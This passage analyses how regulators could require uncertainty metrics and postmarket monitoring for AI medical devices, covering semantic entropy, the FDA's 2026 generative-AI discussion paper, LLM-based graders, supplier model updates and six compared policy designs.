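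Rerunning stored cases works well as a test for other software, but less well for language models, because their answers can vary between runs. A hospital can run stored scans through an unchanged bleed detector and expect identical results, but a language model may answer a question safely one day and dangerously the next. If it gives a dangerous answer to some question 5% of the time, a tester who asks once has a 95% chance of missing the problem. The tester would have to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

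Monitoring takes more work when a system performs many tasks. A chatbot might answer questions about drug doses, rashes and chest pain, and its average score could be good even if its advice about one of them was bad. Monitoring each task separately would require defining the tasks first, then grading enough answers for each one.

### Uncertainty methods for generated text

The simplest way to get an uncertainty estimate from a generative model is to ask it for a percentage confidence in its answer. This works even with a closed product, and a tester can check the percentages with an ordinary calibration plot. But the model generates the percentage as text, just as it generates the answer, so the percentage is not guaranteed to reflect the chance of error.

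The 2026 results on medical images are mixed. *Answer or Defer?* found that the models' confidence poorly predicted whether they were right about brain scans, whereas the *MedJev* model's confidence was more informative. Short answers about images are much easier to grade than a paragraph of advice, so neither result shows how well confidence scores would work for free text.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This assumes that a model's answers tend to vary more when it lacks a sound basis for them. Comparing the exact words would be misleading because a model can express the same answer in many ways.

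Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. A second language model usually does the grouping, by checking whether each of two answers implies the other. Suppose a model gives five answers to a question about the likeliest cause of a patient's chest pain:

| Meaning | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | "Acid reflux", "Probably heartburn", "Stomach acid irritating the gullet" | 60% |
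| Angina | "Reduced blood flow to the heart" | 20% |
| Muscle strain | "A pulled chest muscle" | 20% |

If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.37.

The result would be 0 if all five answers meant the same thing and 2.32 if each meant something different. A method that compared only the wording would give 2.32 here, and would do the same if the model had described acid reflux in five different ways.

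Semantic entropy has several weaknesses as a safety measure:

- A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an entropy of 0. If its training data contained an outdated dose, it might repeat that dose consistently.
- High entropy isn't always a bad sign. If two antibiotics are equally suitable and the model alternates between them, the entropy is 1 even though every answer is acceptable.
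- The grouping can fail. "Give 5 mg" and "give 50 mg" look almost identical, and a mistake there could hide a tenfold difference in dose.
- Five answers are a small sample. If the model mentions angina 20% of the time, there is a 33% chance that none of the five will mention it.
- It ignores how serious each answer is. A 20% share for angina matters far more than a 20% share for a pulled muscle.

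For long texts, software also has to split the text into claims and check each one separately. Generating five answers takes about five times as much computing as generating one, which may be acceptable for a discharge summary but too slow for a live conversation.

A regulator could ask for a deferral curve, which works with any of these methods, so it wouldn't have to choose among them. But even with a good uncertainty method, somebody would still have to mark the test answers right or wrong, which is hard when the answers are text.

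### What the FDA put up for discussion

On 18 August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy and does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes. The 30-page paper contains 26 questions, according to Innolitics, and the comment period closed on 19 October.

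Binding rules are probably a long way off. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from another law firm, points out that the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI led to an action plan in 2021 and to important guidance only years later.

#### Two axes of risk

The FDA would judge the risk of each function on two scales: what the function does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The first runs from giving information to directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second runs from limited to severe harm.

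Innolitics reproduces several of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Software that independently prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would be less risky than software that independently started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

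A directive answer would be just as directive with "talk to your doctor" added. The FDA is also considering whether risk is higher when the user is a patient, who may be unable to spot a mistake, or a generalist rather than a specialist. A conversation can begin with general information and end with instructions, so a tester would have to follow the whole exchange. The agency counts too much caution as an error, as well as too little, because software that sent everyone to an emergency department would cause unnecessary care and anxiety.

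The framework makes sense as a way to decide which products need the most testing. But Covington notes that the FDA does not specify how much scrutiny products in each part of the grid would face, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

#### Testing software like a clinician

The FDA takes its idea for testing before sale from medical training. Nobody tests a doctor on every possible patient, so examiners test a range of abilities and then observe the doctor in practice. The agency is considering the same two stages for generative devices. The first, benchmarking, uses fixed sets of test cases and covers ten elements, which Innolitics lists. They fall into four groups:

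| Group | What testers would examine | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the intended task, and calibration, uncertainty and deferral | Sounding certain about outdated advice |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge, gathering information, calculation and communication | Settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Generalisability | Consistency across repeated runs and rewording, and accuracy for different groups of patients | A different answer to the same question in other words |
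| Acting in several steps | Planning, noticing errors by other software, and stopping for human approval | Taking an irreversible step without asking |

The safety group matters most for the proposal because it includes false confidence as a safety failure in its own right. It comes closer to a general test of uncertainty than the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance. But the FDA is only asking for views, and listing calibration as something to test leaves open which metric to use and what score would pass.

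Public test sets have known problems. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes MedQA, a prominent public test set of multiple-choice questions derived from the US medical licensing exam. A language model may have seen such questions during training, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. The FDA names this problem, as well as tests so easy that every good model passes and cases that don't resemble real patients. According to the law firm WSGR, the agency asks whether independent organisations could keep secret test sets.

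The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take five forms. In rising order of rigour, these are:

1. Running the device on past patients' data.
2. Running it silently alongside current care.
3. Trying it with actors who play patients.
4. Having clinicians judge its output on real cases.
5. A prospective study.

The FDA would not require the last of these for every device. In both stages, testers would examine the finished product rather than the foundation model underneath. This is sensible because the instructions, medical sources and safeguards that a manufacturer adds can affect the answers as much as the model does.

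When there is no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", as quoted by DHInsights. The choice matters because a panel's consensus is often better than a typical member's judgement, so a device could match the median clinician and still fall short of the panel. The agency also asks whether to test the clinician and the software together. The prescribing experiment with GPT-4o is a good reason to do so, because written explanations made wrong advice more persuasive, and a test of the software alone would have missed that effect.

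Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist, argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the FDA skipped the more basic question of how a manufacturer should define what a generative device is supposed to do. Without that definition, a manufacturer has no basis for setting pass marks.

### Monitoring a product that writes

The FDA describes three ways to monitor generative AI devices after sale. The manufacturer could repeat the benchmark tests on a schedule and after any important change. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs. The manufacturer could look for drift in the patients, the data or the model. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether such monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before sale.

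Repeating the benchmark is the easiest option to automate. It can show that a new model version has got worse at drug doses, but the test cases stay the same, so it can't show that the hospital's patients have changed or that staff have started asking different questions. It also requires running each case several times, for the reason given earlier.

Clinician review covers real use, and it can detect common errors with fairly small samples. Suppose 95% of answers are acceptable and a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 90%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Clinicians would need to mark about 150 answers. At five minutes each and $200 an hour, that costs $2,500 for one task, or $50,000 for a product with 20 tasks. Unlike a check for missed bleeds, the review doesn't depend on finding enough sick patients, because every answer can be marked.

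Rare errors are much harder to catch. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a review of 150 answers will contain no dangerous ones about 86% of the time. Reviewers also need the patient's full record, because they can't tell from a summary alone that it omits an allergy.

#### Language models as graders

A language model could grade far more answers than clinicians can. The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could help with monitoring, and how to evaluate them. In 2026 it also commissioned a test of a panel of language models on radiology reports. Innolitics suggests that a company could have people annotate 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and train a model to judge the rest. Although the firm sells this kind of work, the tenfold reduction in human annotation is attractive.

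A grader makes mistakes of its own, and these can distort the error rate badly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries contain a serious error. The grader catches 80% of them but also fails 5% of the good summaries:

| | Summary has an error | Summary is good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader fails it | 40 | 47.5 | 87.5 |
| Grader passes it | 10 | 902.5 | 912.5 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The grader reports an error rate of 8.75% when the true rate is 5%. If clinicians have measured how often the grader is wrong, the company can correct the figure: (0.0875 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05. But the correction works only while the grader's own error rates stay the same. An update to the grader, or a new style of summary, could change those rates and make the product seem better or worse when it hasn't changed.

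A panel of graders helps if its members make different mistakes. If three graders each miss 20% of errors independently, a majority vote misses about 10%. If they all miss the same errors, the vote still misses 20%. The networks in Stanford's Ensemble Monitoring Model, for example, missed some of the same brain bleeds as the commercial device. Language models trained on much of the same text may well share mistakes too, particularly if the grader and the product use the same foundation model.

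The FDA expects whoever grades a device to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. Innolitics quotes the agency as saying that this "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". This independence is useful, but an LLM from another company can still make the same mistakes as the device it grades. A rule should also require clinicians to check a random sample of the grader's decisions, including the summaries it passed, and to repeat this after every update to the grader.

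### When the supplier changes the model

Many companies that make generative products don't build the underlying model. They use a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company often owns and runs on its own computers. The manufacturer sends the model instructions and the patient's information, and receives text in return. If the supplier updates the model, the medical product can change suddenly even though its manufacturer hasn't changed anything.

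Device law generally assumes that the manufacturer controls its product's design. The advisory Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes made by a supplier. They have several options:

- A contract can oblige the supplier to give notice of changes. This costs little, but a small device company may not have the bargaining power to get it, and a supplier may not consider a minor change worth reporting.
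- The manufacturer can fix the version it uses, which stops silent changes for as long as the supplier keeps that version running.
- The manufacturer can run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own computers. The supplier then can't change it, but the manufacturer has to maintain it and may give up some performance.
- The manufacturer can repeat a set of tests every night. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether this would be enough to catch an unannounced change.

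Nightly tests are a good safeguard even with a contract, but they need careful thresholds. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each night, a stable product would set off about 18 false alarms a year. A control chart would produce fewer. The tests should also record features of the output such as length and refusal rate, because these can reveal a new version before anyone has graded an answer.

Once the manufacturer knows about a change, somebody has to decide whether the new version may be used on patients. The FDA is considering a range of approaches:

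| Who approves the change | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer | It tests the new version and keeps a record in its quality system | No outsider checks the decision before release |
| The FDA, in advance | The new version has to pass tests set out in an authorised PCCP | The manufacturer can't predict what its supplier will change |
| The FDA, each time | The manufacturer waits for a new authorisation | The supplier may withdraw the old version first |

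If a supplier gave 90 days' notice before withdrawing a version, and review of the replacement took 130 days, as Fibresolve's review did, the manufacturer would have no authorised model for 40 days. Requiring FDA approval for every supplier update would therefore be unworkable unless suppliers kept old versions running longer.

A plan that specifies the tests instead of the change seems more practical. The manufacturer wouldn't have to know how the next model differs, but would have to show that its product still reaches the agreed scores for each task, including calibration. Hall Render reports that the FDA is considering something similar, with the results from before authorisation as the baseline for later versions. But a new model can fail in ways the old tests don't cover, so clinicians would also need to do extra review in the first weeks after a switch.

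#### Information from the supplier

A manufacturer may not know how its supplier trained a model or where the model tends to fail. The FDA suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File", which the supplier would send to the agency in confidence. It could cover the model's design, training data, known failures, results for different patient groups and commitments to announce updates. With the supplier's permission, a manufacturer could refer to the file in its own application without seeing the contents.

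This could save a lot of repeated work, because reviewers of 50 devices that used the same model could consult one file instead of 50 incomplete descriptions. But the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device is safe. Suppliers also have what the FDA calls "limited incentive to disclose", since medical devices are probably a small part of their business. A voluntary file can't guarantee that suppliers will commit to announcing updates, which is the commitment that matters most for monitoring.

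### What commenters wanted

The FDA received more than 500 comments, and according to RAPS's *GenAI*, the advice varied widely. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and foundation model suppliers, supports the two axes in principle but complains that the FDA gives no consistent basis for placing a device on them. It wants objective criteria with worked examples, and no sharp boundaries where a small change in how a product is described would bring much heavier duties.

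The Chamber also rejects the word "competency", because it could imply that software has general, human-like ability. It prefers testing specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, to identify where a system is reliable, where it isn't and "what uncertainties remain". Supporters of the proposal want something close to this from testing before sale. The Chamber accepts that controls after sale should be proportionate to risk, which is a much weaker position than supporting continuous monitoring of every product.

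*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be held responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the groups believe the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The American Hospital Association took a similar position on other AI devices in 2025. The argument is only partly convincing for generative products, because no single party could explain a decline in performance alone. The hospital knows what happened to the patient, the manufacturer knows its instructions and safeguards, and the model's supplier knows what changed in the model. A rule that made the manufacturer solely responsible would also have to give it rights to information from the hospital and the supplier.

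It isn't clear that the FDA could impose such a rule. Lenz thinks that the agency's ideas for testing before sale fit within existing processes, but that its ideas for monitoring may need new legal powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. US states license doctors, so a device that diagnosed and prescribed on its own might not be fully covered by either state or FDA regulation. If Lenz is right, the FDA could ask for evidence of calibration before a generative device goes on sale, but might need Congress to act before requiring every manufacturer to keep testing afterwards.

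## What forms could a requirement take, and how do they compare?

A requirement for uncertainty metrics and monitoring could range from one national pass mark to a registry that hospitals join by choice. Six designs cover most current proposals, and a regulator could combine several.

A form of requirement that works for one product can fail for another, so this section tries each form on two products. One is a brain-bleed detector in a hospital of Emory's size, which sees about 60 bleeds a week. The other is a hypothetical classifier for a disease that appears in one scan in 1,000. A hospital that does 50 scans a day would see about 18 cases a year.

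### One metric and one pass mark for every device

The simplest rule would set the same limit on the same metric for every device on the market, such as an expected calibration error (ECE) of at most 0.05. Compliance would be easy to check, and buyers could compare products. This is the most literal reading of the demand for uncertainty-aware metrics, but none of the more detailed proposals includes such a rule.

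The main objection is that a manufacturer could meet the limit without making a good product. If the rare-disease classifier gave every patient a risk of zero, it would miss every case, but its ECE in ordinary use would be 0.001. A bleed detector that gave every scan a 2% risk would also pass, with an ECE of 0.045 at Emory, where 6.5% of scans show a bleed. Nobody would sell these products, but a manufacturer would be tempted to tune its product in milder ways to meet the limit. ECE also depends on how the developer groups patients, so a company could try several groupings and report the one with the lowest error.

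The same limit could reject a good product. Suppose the developer tests the classifier on 50 patients, with predicted risks spread evenly from 5% to 95%, and sorts them into ten groups of five. Even if every predicted risk were right, chance alone would produce an average ECE of about 0.15, three times the limit. With 1,000 patients it would be about 0.03. The rule would therefore favour products for common conditions, regardless of quality, because their developers can find more patients to test.

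A regulator could fix some of this by setting a minimum AUC and a minimum number of patients, but the right values depend on the task. Stanford HAI likewise wants the thresholds for its confidence warnings to suit each clinical setting.

A fixed metric can also become obsolete as research advances. Twenty years ago, a regulator might well have required the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, then a common check of calibration. Van Calster and colleagues now call the test outdated, but manufacturers would have had to keep passing it until the rule changed. A technical standard is easier to amend than a statute, though it can still lag behind research by years.

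### A duty to declare and justify a metric

Under the second design, the manufacturer chooses the metric and has to defend the choice. González and colleagues propose something close to this for radiology AI that changes after sale. They complain that neither the FDA's policy on planned changes nor the EU's AI Act defines what counts as a deterioration. They want manufacturers to settle these points before approval:

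- Which metrics suit the clinical use, including measures of robustness and risk.
- How much weight each metric gets, and what happens if some get worse while the overall result improves.
- How the company will collect test cases, and what it will do if a new version is better for some patients and worse for others.
- How large a change counts as substantial, and which statistical test will confirm it.

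They also think a model should come with methods for estimating its confidence in each prediction, so their proposal covers both uncertainty and monitoring.

For the two example products, a sensible declaration might look like this:

| | Brain-bleed detector | Rare-disease classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Sensitivity, specificity and a deferral curve | Specificity at each hospital, and sensitivity pooled across 20 hospitals |
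| Sensitivity that triggers action | 85%, down from 90% | 80%, down from 90% |
| Confirmed cases needed | About 253 | About 69 |
| Time to collect them | About a month | About ten weeks |
| Response | Check the scanners, warn radiologists, then adjust or suspend the software | Review every missed case, and have a specialist centre read doubtful scans |

The response plan also has to name the people responsible for the tool. Marcus Schabacker, head of the non-profit ECRI, argues that hospitals should decide who has authority over a tool before introducing it, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). The article adds that someone must be responsible for overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit and deciding when it is safe to restart.

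Two consensus documents support this design in broad terms. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023) is a guideline that 117 experts from 50 countries developed over two years. It has six principles (fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability) and 30 best practices, from design to monitoring. It is advice to developers, not a draft law. Experts can also agree more easily on a principle such as robustness than on an acceptable number of missed bleeds.

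The European Society of Radiology's recommendations, reported by Cuocolo and colleagues, are closer to daily practice. One of them shows why the metric has to fit the task. Some software sharpens images from a faster or lower-dose scan, and hospitals don't normally produce a conventional image for comparison. The society says hospitals may need to collect some conventional images to assess the software's performance. It also wants monitoring systems from different companies to share common standards, because a hospital with 20 products would otherwise have a separate dashboard for each.

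The weakness of this design is that companies would set the limits their own products are tested against. A manufacturer has a reason to choose a wide tolerance, because detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 75% takes only about 33 confirmed cases. The maker of the rare-disease classifier could truthfully say that it can't test for a smaller fall, and its product could miss two and a half times as many patients before anyone had to act.

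A regulator could limit this by publishing a default for each type of device and making companies justify any departure from it. The regulator would need reviewers who can judge whether those justifications are sound. Making the declarations public would also help, because hospitals could see which of two bleed detectors had the looser tolerance.

### Surveillance only where there is concern

*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), from the US health-policy think tank Paragon Health Institute, argues that monitoring every device would waste money and widen the gap between rich and poor hospitals. It proposes concentrating extra surveillance on devices that could seriously harm patients and for which there are objective reasons to expect unpredictable outputs. Participation would be voluntary.

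"Unpredictable" here means only that the same input can produce different outputs, either immediately or months later. Warning signs include a model that keeps learning after it is sold, AI-generated training data, training data from patients unlike those the model is used on, and the use of a large language model.

A model that keeps learning would undergo its original pre-sale test again after one, three, six and 12 months, and then every year. Retesting is cheap because the scans and reference labels already exist. For devices whose design makes outputs vary, hospitals would track false positives and false negatives in real use. They would monitor all other devices through their ordinary safety reporting, adapted to record problems with AI.

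This design would concentrate tests on the products most likely to need them, and small companies with simple products would face few new costs. But it depends on somebody knowing which products need attention, and the chosen warning signs miss drift in locked models, a common problem. A locked bleed detector trained on representative scans is perfectly predictable in Coleman and Pencina's sense, so it would get no extra surveillance, even though it can still drift, as Kopanitsa's unchanged models did. The paper cites Epic's original sepsis model as an infamous failure, but that model's main fault was Epic's definition of sepsis, not variable outputs.

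Without measurement, staff would have to notice a decline in performance themselves. Suppose the bleed detector's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% in a hospital with 30 radiologists. It would miss about 12 bleeds a week instead of six, so each radiologist would come across a missed bleed about twice every five weeks instead of once, a change few would notice. With the rare-disease classifier, the whole hospital would see about four missed cases a year instead of two. Voluntary reports to ECRI would also depend on staff noticing the decline.

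Repeating the original test wouldn't reveal a change in patients or scanners either. Coleman and Pencina allow hospitals to add their own cases, which would help but would bring back the labelling costs they want to avoid.

Targeting products by the severity of possible harm is easier to defend, because a regulator can judge severity from what a product does. The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices, according to 24x7. Targeting by signs of trouble would work better if every product had at least a simple automatic check, such as a count of alerts, and an unusual result triggered fuller testing.

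### Monitoring supplied by the vendor

In a brief, Stanford HAI recommends that policymakers consider making vendors enable performance monitoring as a condition of deployment. It prefers this to regulating each application after the fact, and argues that hospitals are too unevenly equipped to monitor performance alone. A vendor with several products would designate at least one core system to apply the same safety standards to all of them.

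The word "enable" could mean that a vendor must run the checks, investigate alarms and report the results, or only that it must let hospitals export the software's outputs. The second version would cost the vendor little and leave small hospitals no better off than they are now. A rule would have to specify which version it requires.

Full vendor monitoring could collect 253 confirmed cases for the bleed detector in about three days if 100 hospitals each saw a tenth as many bleeds as Emory and sent back the diagnoses. The vendor could also compare hospitals, which would help it find a local fault that an overall average would hide.

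The rare-disease classifier is a harder case. With 20 customers, its maker would need about eight months to collect 253 cases. An ensemble like Stanford's would not help, because too few labelled scans exist to train it. Cost would be a problem too. *Beyond the Algorithm*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that regulation over a product's whole life is already raising barriers to entry and concentrating the market.

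The most serious objection to monitoring by the vendor is the conflict of interest. A company that finds a decline in its own product's performance may lose sales, and it controls many of the choices that determine whether a decline shows up. It could set a high alarm threshold, exclude scans that the software failed to process, or average one hospital's poor results with good results from 99 others. Stanford HAI recognises part of this problem and suggests that an independent regulatory or certifying body may need to oversee the monitoring. That body would need the underlying data, not only the vendor's summary.

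### Shared infrastructure

A shared system would let hospitals and manufacturers pool their results instead of each building their own. The United States has just started to pay for a shared system. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that it had won an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use. According to Health Data Management, Schabacker had described the work two weeks earlier but gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names.

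*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), a blog post by a doctor who researches health AI, reports that ECRI will set up an advisory group of US hospitals and analyse more than 12 months of data from devices in use. ECRI will then publish interactive dashboards and independent evaluations. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027, so useful results are unlikely before 2028.

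Yesil calls this a nationwide, real-time system, whereas Schabacker spoke of developing a framework with hospitals' help. Schabacker's more modest version seems more likely at first. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI-enabled devices. If 50 hospitals joined and each used five of them, the project could cover at most 250 devices, and many fewer if the hospitals used the same popular products. Hospitals that volunteer are also likely to be better at managing AI than those that don't, so the project's results may look better than results nationwide would.

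This design would suit the bleed detector, because many participating hospitals would use the same product. Pooling is the only realistic way to measure the rare-disease classifier's sensitivity, but a project that starts with popular products may never include the classifier. If three participating hospitals used it, they would together see about 55 cases a year, still too few to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% within a year.

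A registry can also help find the cause of a problem. Coleman and Pencina, whose proposal includes one, explain that a bad result at one hospital points to its patients or procedures, while bad results everywhere point to the product. They would have hospitals and the manufacturer review such trends first and send only device-related ones to the FDA. This would save the agency time, but it would give the manufacturer a say in whether its own product was at fault.

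Earlier projects suggest that this kind of system takes a long time to build. Congress told the FDA in 2007 to create an active safety system for medical products. That system, Sentinel, leaves data with hospitals and insurers but converts them to a common format. Coleman and Pencina say it became a full system only in 2016. Sentinel has since detected risks from blood thinners and diabetes drugs, but Coleman and Pencina doubt that it could monitor AI without changes, because a model's accuracy depends so much on local staff, procedures and patients. In 2016 the FDA also funded NESTcc, a centre for real-world evidence on devices, which later chose the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton as a partner for its own surveillance programme.

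#### Accreditation

Accreditation would add some pressure to take part. In radiology accreditation, peers check whether an imaging facility meets professional standards. The American College of Radiology is developing a version for AI, and Stanford HAI wants it to include real-time monitoring. This would cover hospitals, which device law mostly does not regulate. A reviewer could ask to see the latest control chart for the bleed detector and ask who investigated the last alarm.

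A hospital can decline voluntary accreditation, though, and those with the weakest monitoring have the most reason to. Insurers could change that by paying only for scans at accredited sites. A small hospital that couldn't meet the standard might then give up the software, or lose income it needs for patient care.

#### Testing laboratories and local units

The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, has proposed shared "assurance labs" that would test models on data from several health systems and publish the results. Coleman and Pencina object that this testing would largely repeat what the FDA does before a product is sold, and that big technology companies and rich hospitals might dominate the labs.

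They also criticise the opposite proposal, in which accredited units inside each hospital would validate every tool, much as US hospital laboratories must check their own tests. Most hospitals lack the staff, and hundreds of them would repeat the same work. Coleman and Pencina think the combined cost could greatly exceed the cost of developing the product. This is plausible for the rare-disease classifier, since no single unit would see enough cases.

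### Earlier access in return for monitoring

In the last design, the regulator accepts more uncertainty before sale and the manufacturer agrees to resolve it afterwards. Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *The Regulation of Uncertainty*, favour a shift in this direction so that good products reach patients sooner. The FDA is considering a similar exchange for generative AI, and Britain's National Commission recommends a more cautious version, staged authorisation.

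The case for it is strongest where evidence before sale is scarce. Suppose the rare-disease classifier finds 45 of 50 cases in its pre-sale test. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 78% to 97%, which is too wide to tell a good product from a mediocre one. A year of use in 20 hospitals would add about 365 cases and narrow the interval to about 3 percentage points either side of the result. If the classifier found five patients a year at each of those hospitals whom doctors would have missed, delaying its sale by two years would leave 200 patients undiagnosed. Some questions, such as how doctors react to the software, also can't be answered well until they use it.

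The argument is much weaker for the bleed detector. A company can find hundreds of bleeds in stored scans within weeks, so it has little excuse for leaving the detector's sensitivity uncertain. Earlier access would mostly save the company money.

The danger is that the manufacturer can sell its product right away, but patients may never benefit from the study it agreed to do. The manufacturer has little to gain from finishing the study, because the product earns money either way and the results can only be bad news or confirm what the company has been telling customers. The longer hospitals use the product, the harder it becomes for a regulator to remove it.

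The evidence on whether companies would finish such studies is indirect but not encouraging. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and publications for every AI-enabled device with US authorisation up to December 2025. Only 34 devices had a link to a registered prospective trial, and 12 had posted results. Three had evidence on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission. Some of the trials may still have been running, and regulators had not necessarily ordered them, so 12 of 34 is not a completion rate. But the low numbers suggest that companies rarely produce this evidence when they can sell their devices without it.

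The FDA also has little experience ordering surveillance. Coleman and Pencina report that fewer than ten studies a year began over the previous decade under Section 522, which authorizes such orders. An exchange that covered even a tenth of AI-enabled devices would involve more than 100 products.

An authorisation that lapsed unless the company delivered its results would protect patients better than a promise to deliver them, because delay would cost the company money. Britain may soon have something similar in purchasing, though not in device law. Yesil reports that draft guidance would limit five AI tools for prostate cancer imaging to a two-year trial period in the NHS instead of full adoption.

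However, an expiry date can be unfair to makers of rare-disease products. If only two hospitals bought the classifier, collecting 253 cases would take about seven years. The regulator would then have to withdraw a product that might be good or keep extending the deadline, which would leave only a promise to collect the cases. A requirement to enter every case in a shared registry would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could check compliance after a month.

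### The six designs side by side

In the table, detection power means the chance of noticing a real loss of accuracy in time to act. The legal entries describe the likely position, which a court or future guideline could change.

| Design | Burden | Detection power | Enforceability | Legal authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One metric and pass mark | Low for the bleed detector; may exclude the rare-disease classifier | Poor, because useless models can pass | High: a product passes or fails | US: rules for each device type, or a new law for all. EU: technical standards under the AI Act |
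| Declare and justify | Moderate, with much of the work in review | Good for bleeds if the tolerance is strict; limited for the rare disease without pooling | Moderate: depends on skilled reviewers | US: rules for each device type, or a new law. EU: mostly in place from August 2028 |
| Only where there is concern | Low | Poor for a locked bleed detector; poor for the rare disease because cases are few | Low while voluntary | None while voluntary; US Section 522 allows some compulsory studies |
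| Supplied by the vendor | High for vendors, especially small ones | Very good for bleeds if hospitals share diagnoses; slow for the rare disease | Moderate: needs an independent check of the data | US: probably a new law for products already on sale. EU: builds on existing surveillance duties |
| Shared infrastructure | High to set up, then low for each product | Good for bleeds; the best option for the rare disease if enough users join | Low while voluntary; higher if insurers require accreditation | None to start; a new law to compel participation |
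| Earlier access for monitoring | Low before sale, high afterwards | Good for bleeds if studies finish; slow for the rare disease | Low with a promise, high with an expiry date | US and Britain: probably new law for general use |
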